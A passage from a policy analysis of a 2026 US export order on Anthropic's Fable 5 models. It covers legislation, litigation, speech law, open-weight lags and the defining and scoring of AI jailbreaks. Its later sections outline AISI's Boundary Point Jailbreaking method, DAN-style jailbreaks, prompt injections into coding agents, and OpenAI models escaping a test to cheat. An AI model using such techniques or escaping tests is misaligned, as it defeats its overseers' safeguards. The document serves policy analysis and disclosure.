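Congress has considered giving Commerce the power it claimed in June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports, and that the bill would let it regulate remote access separately. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as evidence that existing law does not give Commerce this power. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt.

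Much of the support for the bill focuses on chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, says the bill would stop foreign adversaries from using the cloud to access advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. The House text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, is broad enough to cover hosted models too, but the Senate's version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is much narrower.

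| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of certain adversary countries, including China |
| What they use | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| How they reach it | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure, from outside the United States |
| What Commerce must find | That use of the item could pose a serious security or foreign-policy risk | That its use has demonstrated such a risk, for example by training a model that automates cyberattacks |
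| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |
| The Canadian engineer | Covered, if the model is an item and Commerce makes the finding | Not covered |

The Senate version would mostly affect Chinese companies that rent American chips to train their own hacking models. It would not affect their use of Fable 5, because a finished model that answers questions is not rented infrastructure, and model weights are no longer on the control list. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the House bill as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, and neither version appears to have become law.

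In the meantime Commerce has found another way to restrict remote use of chips. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence or, as Morrison Foerster reports, "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around limits on physical shipments. BIS is controlling remote use through the chip, which is plainly a shipped item, and so is reading its powers more cautiously than Lutnick did in June.

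### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, challenged the June order in court. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its programmers include Canadians who work from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company sued the federal government in Washington on June 23, asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek an injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the case.

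Legion argues that the order exceeded the powers in the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are protected informational materials.

Legion was a useful plaintiff because its Canadian programmers have no apparent link to the military-intelligence users Lutnick named. But Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on its claims. The government can now argue that nothing is left to decide, though Legion can answer that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. Even if the case proceeds, the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would probably have to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than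 showing that it acted unreasonably.

### Whether a model is speech

Even a clear statute could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The argument dates from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper about it. The government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A district court held that his source code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other.

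The *Bernstein* ruling was narrow. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the panel did not extend it to object code, which gives instructions to a machine, and that the ruling is not binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing.

*Junger v. Daley* did set a precedent, though only for the states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 the appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason. The government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it.

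EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. It accepts that real cyber risks may eventually justify limited rules, but objects to an order imposed on one company without clear standards. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The encryption cases seem to support their view of weights, because people don't learn ideas by reading billions of numbers. But researchers do study published weights to find out how models work, which is closer to what cryptographers did with Snuffle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still wants any licensing system for weights to include First Amendment protections.

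A ban on access raises the different problem of restricting speech, because people use models to write. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people create with a model, even though the model has no speech rights. The June order applied to a foreign student in California who wanted help with a political essay just as it did to the engineer, whose code review may be a weak example of speech.

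Mark and Scher nevertheless expect courts to allow a licensing system for model releases if it has proper procedural safeguards, and they support one. They also think Congress would have to authorise it, because courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes such an important decision. Lutnick had no new statute and published no standard. A company that received a similar letter would probably do better to argue that Commerce lacked the power to send it than to argue that a model is speech.

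### Europe and the Wassenaar lists

The engineer's nationality would matter much less in Europe. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation controls listed software and technology that leave the EU, and it has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. If she worked in Berlin and used a model hosted in Paris, her Canadian passport would normally make no difference.

If she used the same model from Toronto, European lawyers could have much the same argument as American ones. Under EU rules, a company exports listed software when it makes the software available electronically to someone outside the Union, and whether a hosted model's provider does this or only makes the model's answers available is debatable. The EU's catch-all rules for unlisted items also cover some military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and surveillance tools that governments might use for repression.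 A general fear of cyberattacks is not enough to trigger them, although member states can add national controls for public security.

The EU takes much of its control list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is also the source of the American entries on intrusion software. Wassenaar is not legally binding, so each member has to write the lists into its own law. Members can change the lists only by consensus, so a new entry for model weights would need the agreement of every member, including Russia.

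## Whether export control would keep the capability from attackers

Restricting a model makes people safer only if it hinders attackers more than defenders. Governments have tried to keep encryption, hacking tools and spyware from particular buyers, and those attempts are the best available evidence of which side such restrictions hinder more.

### Encryption, intrusion software and spyware

While the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, its companies could easily export only weak versions. In the mid-1990s Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else one with 40-bit keys. An eavesdropper may have to try about a trillion keys to break 40-bit encryption, and more than 10^38 to break 128-bit encryption. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using spare computing time on ordinary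 workstations.

The rule presumably let American intelligence read more foreign traffic for some years, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. But it did little to stop anyone who sought out strong encryption, because researchers had published the methods and foreign companies sold products that used them. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, that strict American controls on encryption, night-vision equipment, communications satellites and high-performance computers led buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives.

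The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules in 1996, and from 2000 it let companies export most retail products after a single review. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak export-grade keys made to comply with the earlier rules, and that an attacker could trick some browsers, including those of Americans, into using them.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their dual-use list in 2013, mainly to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They defined it roughly as software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make the machine run an outsider's instructions. The entry covered the tools and technology behind such software, not the software itself. But a researcher who reports a new flaw to a foreign software maker may have to explain how to exploit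 it, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. Luta Security says the wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence.

In 2015 HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers reported flaws to manufacturers, because of legal complications from the Wassenaar export controls. BIS proposed American rules that year but dropped them after security companies objected. Wassenaar members had not aimed the controls at defenders, but they did not agree on exemptions for disclosure and incident response until 2017, four years after adopting the controls. The American version took effect in 2022.

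Controls have worked better against spyware companies, which have offices, staff and a government that can refuse them a licence. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked files revealed its sales to repressive governments. In 2023, after FinFisher had collapsed, German prosecutors charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Israel, however, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus, and some approved customers used it against journalists and politicians. After the United States blacklisted NSO in 2021, Israel reportedly cut the list of countries where its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. A licence can keep a product from buyers the licensing government wants to refuse, as long as the seller has no competitor outside that government's reach.

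### How long a lead lasts

The value of an export control depends on how soon one of Anthropic's competitors offers attackers the same ability. For other closed models, that may be a matter of weeks. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same spring as Mythos Preview, and the June order did not cover it. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the government's reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Their availability was probably part of the reason for the reversal, though Anthropic had also agreed to new commitments.

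Rival closed models have their own safeguards, so the more important delay is the time until anyone can download an equivalent model. AISI has measured this delay for cyber skills, as has the research group Epoch AI in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) measured it for general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
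|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Opus 4.6, on narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5, on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models on a combined cyber index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |
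| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier closed models, on general ability | 93 days |

In December AISI concluded that its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag had broadly held. Open-weight models therefore seem to catch up more slowly on hacking than on general ability, but an export control could still help for less than a year.

The average hides large differences between tasks. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of 32 on average in the company network test, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished only one of ten attempts, but that may be enough for an attacker who can retry, since ten more attempts at that rate would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. But retrying doesn't help with tasks a model never completes, such as the most serious browser exploits in the same tests.

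Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of one long run on a simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.

### Distillation and stolen weights

A rival can catch up sooner by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Disclosures in February 2026 documented industrial-scale distillation, and Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models. A rule that bars foreign users would not necessarily stop this, because someone already willing to open accounts under false names can also lie about nationality.

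It is less clear how much hacking skill passes from one model to another in this way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at exploits. A plausible reason is that Anthropic's classifiers block most exploit work, so anyone copying the answers would collect a lot of ordinary programming and little hacking. If so, the safeguards slow down rivals as well as criminals. But the delay may be brief, since hacking skill tends to follow from programming skill, and Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on the new networks within months.

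The industry disagrees with the government about whether distillation is theft. CEPA reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than twenty other companies signed a letter that rejected a ban on open weights and denied that Kimi was based on stolen material. They described distillation as a technique every major laboratory uses, and wanted narrower legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying. Many of the signatories profit from open models, but OpenAI, whose models others have reportedly distilled, also signed a few days later.

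An attacker who stole a model's weights would get its capability without any lag and, like the user of an open-weight model, could run it without the developer's safeguards. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would fit on a portable drive. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

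Export law adds little protection against the theft of model weights, because stealing them is already a crime. It would help by making security a condition of a licence, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for companies that wanted to store weights abroad.

### Chokepoints in the supply chain

Someone who has the weights still needs chips to run them, and a developer needs far more chips to train a successor. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if, and only if, they target the right chokepoints, places where a government can interrupt supply.

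Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for export control. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues for restricting their export. He expects computing power to be the decisive factor in the competition between the United States and China, because leadership increasingly depends on the ability to train larger models and run more experiments. He argues that China's best chips are much less capable than America's and are falling further behind, largely because of export controls.

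In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They write that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions, and that the restrictions may have sped this up by pushing China to build cheaper models and give them away. They also note that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed limited exports, even though the H200 outperforms the Chinese alternatives.

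Both accounts can be right about the facts, since Feith compares chips while Graylin and Rosenwasser compare models. They disagree about how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls, which nobody can observe. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a position between them, arguing that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power but that developers have partly made up for it with more efficient algorithms. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* similarly concludes that controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

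A control on attackers only has to buy time, so the chip controls are easier to defend as a cyber measure than as a plan for economic leadership. But they act on future models and do almost nothing about a model that is already public, because an attacker who can complete a long run for $46 doesn't need a data centre. A chip shortage would hinder a state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once more than it would hinder a criminal gang.

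Governments could intervene more directly by controlling the publication of weights. Washington could require American developers to get a licence first, but the open-weight models closest to the frontier in cyber capability are Chinese, and Just Security expects that limits on American releases would mainly send users to Chinese models. Beijing has more influence over those models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Moonshot nevertheless published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. An agreement between the two governments to control publication could achieve more than either could alone, although each would have to trust the other not to keep the strongest models for its own hackers.

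Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that controls drive customers away. The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted a model as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". GLM-5.2 must have taken months to develop, so the order cannot have caused its development, but it did give Z.ai a selling point. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise probably came before June, and low prices must account for some of it.

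Market share affects security in a way that Graylin and Rosenwasser do not stress. When customers move from a hosted model to one they run themselves, the provider can no longer monitor their use. That is harmless when the customer is a bank, but it makes private use of such models more normal, so a criminal's use attracts less attention.

Reinsch thinks neither side has a good answer. He says advocates of strict control underestimate the damage to American industry, while advocates of selling everywhere ignore the certainty that some products will reach China and Russia. He prefers faster innovation. But faster innovation in cyber models also gives attackers better models to steal or copy.

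### What the June shutdown cost defenders

The clearest evidence of harm to defenders is the open letter of June 14, in which security leaders also asked Lutnick to have the analysis behind the controls re-examined. Moussouris, who signed it, writes for Luta Security that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon research. Their letter is therefore strong evidence that practitioners value the models, but it does little to establish how dangerous the jailbreak was.

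Nobody has published an estimate of how many breaches the shutdown allowed or how many repairs it delayed. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws by late May and 5,087 by November 2, or about 22 a day. If the shutdown had stopped all of this work for eighteen days, it would have delayed around 400 reports, which is a rough upper bound for Anthropic's disclosures alone. The number of delayed patches was presumably much smaller, because Anthropic could probably continue some of the work with older models and most of the disclosed flaws were still unpatched in November.

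After the shutdown, Fable 5 users could still get cybersecurity help from Opus 4.8, which had already been answering their blocked requests. But they lost a better tool for ordinary programming, including the code repair that Moussouris considers most valuable. The Glasswing partners lost more, though they had been using Mythos 5 for only three days.

Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate how many engineers a ban on foreign nationals would affect. They say it locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, and cite a foreign-born share of up to 70% of technical staff. But many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them.

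Defenders may continue to distrust hosted models even after access is restored. A hospital that relies on one to check its software now has to plan for suddenly losing it. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has urged customers to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate". Defenders who follow this advice accept somewhat less capable models in exchange for reliable access, while attackers can keep using whichever model is available.

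### Vetted access

A provider can try to avoid this loss by giving its strongest model only to people it has checked. Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that AI security increasingly resembles fraud prevention, and that policy should focus on access to models, including cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. A later article from the same site, *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail and let defensive tools spread widely.

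Anthropic chooses Glasswing partners for the software they maintain, which keeps the group small and gives the model to those whose repairs protect the most people. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, instead lets individual defenders apply by verifying their identity and lets companies apply for whole teams. Identity checks admit many more defenders, including freelance testers, but they don't establish what an applicant intends to do. They still discourage some criminals, who would have to risk using their real names or obtain false ones.

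Both approaches tend to leave out defenders without a large employer or a contact at the company. Restricting access by nationality excludes even more of them. When Lutnick eased the order on June 26, partners abroad had to wait, although much of the software that American companies run comes from other countries. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, lives in Sweden, so an American-only list would exclude the person best placed to fix a flaw in a program that billions of devices use.

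Each additional partner also increases the risk that access will leak. If, for illustration, each partner independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a five-month head start, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with 12 partners and 63% with 100. An employee might share a password, or a partner might have business ties that the provider overlooked, as officials reportedly feared with a South Korean telecommunications company. If the provider hosts the model, it can close the leak once it notices, which it could not do if the weights were stolen.

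Attackers can also learn about flaws from the fixes, which open-source projects often publish in their code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to visit a website. An attacker without access to Mythos 5 can therefore exploit the flaws it finds by giving the published fixes to a weaker model.

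Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses the same experiment and points out that an attacker would still have to set up the website and get people to visit it. That makes the exploits less dangerous than their price suggests, but criminals have long been luring people to websites. Projects that take part in a programme like Glasswing could reduce the danger by publishing the fix and the update at the same time. If the fix comes out first, attackers can use it as a hint to the vulnerability before users get the update, and they will get such hints faster as repairs speed up.

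### A break-even calculation

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Let *D* be the number of months for which a control delays attackers and *A* the harm avoided in each of those months. Let *L* be the number of months for which defenders go without the model and *S* the extra harm they suffer in each. The control is worthwhile if

*D* × *A* > *L* × *S*

The figures in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

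| Policy | *D* | *A* | *L* | *S* | Harm avoided minus harm suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use the model until an open-weight equivalent appears | 5 months | $40 million | 5 months | $60 million | $200m − $300m = −$100m |
| Vetted defenders may use it, with some leakage | 5 months | $30 million | 5 months | $12 million | $150m − $60m = +$90m |
| Nobody may use it for 18 days, while rivals offer nearly the same ability | 0.6 months | $4 million | 0.6 months | $20 million | $2.4m − $12m = −$9.6m |

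Under a complete ban the two periods are equal, so the months cancel out and the result depends only on whether the model helps attackers or defenders more. Vetted access changes the result mainly by reducing *S*. In the second row, vetted access would break even at an *A* of $12 million, so leaks could remove 70% of the $40 million monthly benefit before the policy stopped being worthwhile. In the third row, both sides can switch to another model, which makes *A* and *S* smaller. Defenders still lose more in this example because they must move their work to a new tool, while the few attackers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards gained little from it.

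Current evidence supports an estimate for *D* of about four to seven months for an ability that no other model offers. *A* is much harder to estimate. In early autumn Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He considered GLM-5.3 equally capable, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of new harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including in GitLab, and people called it "Black October". On October 30 Lambert largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He still expected faster growth in incidents rather than a sudden change in the kind of risk.

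His evidence suggests a moderate *A*, but disclosures are not attacks, and many of them may come from defenders who are searching harder. GLM-5.3 may also have been too weak for a fair test. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test, but its weights have been public only since November.

The inequality also wrongly treats *A* and *L* as independent. If defenders cannot use the model during the delay, attackers will find the same flaws open when they eventually get the same ability, so most of the harm is only postponed. Even defenders with access have to patch what they find. Suppose they find 1,000 serious flaws during a five-month head start and patch one in eight, the proportion Anthropic reported in November. When an open-weight equivalent arrives, 875 flaws are still open. If maintainers had enough help to patch half, 500 would be open, and the same delay would have let them patch four times as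 many flaws.

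## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI model

When David Sacks told Anthropic to fix Fable 5, he meant a flaw in the model itself, not the flaws in other people's software that defenders are rushing to patch. People use "vulnerability" for at least four different problems with a model, and fixing one often does nothing to fix another.

### Four problems with one name

Models run inside ordinary programs, which have ordinary bugs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a bug that let an attacker run commands on a user's computer. The security company Expel's article *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists an update to version 1.0.111 as the fix. The update changes the program but not the model's weights.

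In a jailbreak, the user gets past the model's own safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an early example called "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. The victim is usually someone outside the conversation, such as the owner of a computer that the user then attacks.

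In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and the model follows them when it reads the material. AVID, a public database of AI flaws, lists a case in which malicious documentation could make the programming agent Cursor write files wherever the attacker chose.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The techniques overlap, but the defences differ. A company can protect its staff from injection by limiting which files and accounts an agent can access. Those limits do little to stop a jailbreak by a user who only wants the model's answer.

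Sometimes no safeguard has failed, and critics object to an ability that the developer meant to allow. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, meaning that it behaves as its developer intended. Someone who calls such an ability a vulnerability is disagreeing with the developer's policy, which engineers can't settle by finding a bug.

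A flaw that a model finds in someone else's program, such as a hole that Fable 5 finds in Firefox, is a vulnerability in that program, not in the model. One incident can involve both a software vulnerability and a problem with the model's behavior. CSIS describes how OpenAI models broke out of a test in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then took information from Hugging Face that helped them cheat. Patching that flaw would close the route but would not reduce the models' tendency to cheat.

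### The missing specification

A software vulnerability lets someone make a program do something its owner did not permit, so anyone who reports one needs some idea of what the owner did permit. Much of this is unwritten, and software makers sometimes insist that a reported flaw is a feature. But there is usually little doubt, as with OpenBSD, where no written rule was needed to establish that a forged message should not crash the machine.

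According to *No CVE No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, the usual classifications assume that a flaw has a clear root cause, steps that reproduce it, affected versions, and a vendor responsible for the fix. Jailbreaks fit these assumptions badly. Nobody can identify which of a model's billions of weights cause the flaw, and the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The provider of a hosted model can adjust a classifier without renaming the model, so users learn little from a version number. The vendor of an open-weight model cannot repair other people's copies.

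A model has a policy instead of a specification, and a policy on hacking has unclear boundaries. Anthropic's line between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws depends on what rival models can do and on which flaw the search finds. A classifier has to screen the request before anyone knows which flaw that will be.

Training makes the line even harder to draw. CNAS explains that a model or classifier learns where to refuse from examples, so it only approximates the boundary its developer intended. In February 2026 AISI developed a method of exploiting this called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. An attacker normally can't tell from a flat refusal how close an attempt came to succeeding. AISI's method adds random distortion to a batch of forbidden requests until some succeed, and uses the proportion that succeed as a score. The attacker then adjusts an added piece of text to keep the score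 high while reducing the distortion, until the requests read normally and still succeed.

In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS reports, based on Anthropic's documentation, that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the technique to longer agent tasks within days. But Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if AISI's technique unlocked only part of what the safeguards block.

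Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. This presumably applies only to models that have to be useful, since a filter that blocked everything would withstand any prompt. If every useful model can be jailbroken, finding a jailbreak does not by itself show that a particular model is defective, and the finder also has to show what the jailbreak lets users do.

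### Whether Fable 5 was misbehaving

Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code", which was much the same task. At least one of those responses was presumably a mistake, but the inconsistency does not show which one.

Anthropic's four categories of cyber request do not yield a single answer either, because the same work fell into three of them. Repairing simple flaws is benign, finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use, and writing an exploit, as Fable 5 did in one case, is high-risk dual use.

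Anthropic described the finding in different ways. Axios reports that during the dispute the company told officials the finding did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In its June 30 post, Anthropic called the technique a "reported bypass", a term that Luta Security rejects.

Judging the filter and the policy separately makes these positions easier to reconcile. The filter failed, but nobody has publicly shown that the technique defeated the policy's purpose, which was to keep attackers from getting abilities they could not get elsewhere. Moussouris objects that the filter was too strict to begin with, so in her view the refusal was the error.

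A filter failure alone did not justify Sacks's demand. Failing to block routine code repair is hardly a reason to withdraw a model when the classifier can be adjusted instead.

### CVE, CVSS and the reporting channels

The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software companies, assign the identifiers.

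In 2026 the CVE list covers bugs in the software around models and at least some prompt injections. Prompt injection has its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion catalogue of the types of mistake that cause flaws. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page run by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, shows 32 vulnerability records that refer to the entry. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an example from August in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. The software was supposed to ask a human before running Python code, but a crafted prompt could bypass this step. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. The case suits the CVE system well because the rule was clear and the prompt plainly broke it.

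Systems that assign identifiers to vulnerabilities mostly leave out jailbreaks. OpenAI assigns identifiers to flaws in its own products, but excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says or does (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally gives no identifier to flaws on its servers, since its identifiers are mainly for software it distributes. A jailbreak of a hosted model would be excluded for both reasons. AVID does number jailbreaks. However, it classifies one from February, which used an "urgent health inquiry" to get past several models' guardrails, as a "measurement" rather than an "advisory".

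The people who run the CVE list have been more concerned with AI as a tool for finding flaws. At a forum in July, the CVE Program (2026) discussed how rising numbers of reports were straining everyone who checks, catalogues and fixes the flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would give leading AI companies a role in cataloguing the flaws their models find.

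The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Many organisations have used the score to decide what to patch first, with mixed results. Resilient Cyber cites research that found patching by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has dropped CVSS as the basis for federal patching deadlines and adopted a decision method called SSVC. Resilient Cyber says this is because a CVSS score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected machine.

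Someone who finds a software flaw affecting several companies can report it to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 the centre has accepted reports, worked with the affected vendors on fixes, and arranged for everyone to keep the details private until a fix is ready, though no vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues for similar treatment of jailbreaks. In July researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process, but it depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

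Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks to them directly. Both companies' programmes for biological, chemical and nuclear topics require researchers to sign broad confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but it doesn't require such an agreement and it lets researchers tell other affected companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

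### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
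- Breadth is how many different targets and types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill in using models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public prompt gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

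The sum determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, could not be fixed soon, or became more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak.

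A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad, easy or public the technique is. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's examples include a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials, rated CJS-0, and, at the top of the scale, a CJS-4 jailbreak that anyone can look up and that stops the model from refusing many kinds of hacking work.

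Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in log4j, a software component that many programs use to record events. *Log4shell*, a paper from the NDSS security conference, explains that an attacker could send a specially crafted string that made log4j contact an outside server and run code from it. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and scoring would have continued to the other axes. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the gain is zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

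The example is clear but could mislead an assessor, because a technique that gets a model to find Log4Shell today might also get it to find an unknown flaw in other code. The assessor should therefore test the technique on unfamiliar software before scoring it zero.

The Amazon finding has the same difficulty, since the researchers used known and planted flaws. Neither side has published a CJS score for it, but their descriptions suggest roughly these results:

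| Axis | Anthropic's account | The administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws | High: Sacks compared the result to a cyber weapon |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, if the request works on most code |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Medium: a simple request, followed by manual work |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High: any programmer might type the request |
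| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Anthropic would also dispute the breadth score, because it called the jailbreak narrow, but the first axis accounts for most of the difference. The scale would have supported urgent action if officials had evidence that the technique worked on flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, but not if they had only the examples in Amazon's report.

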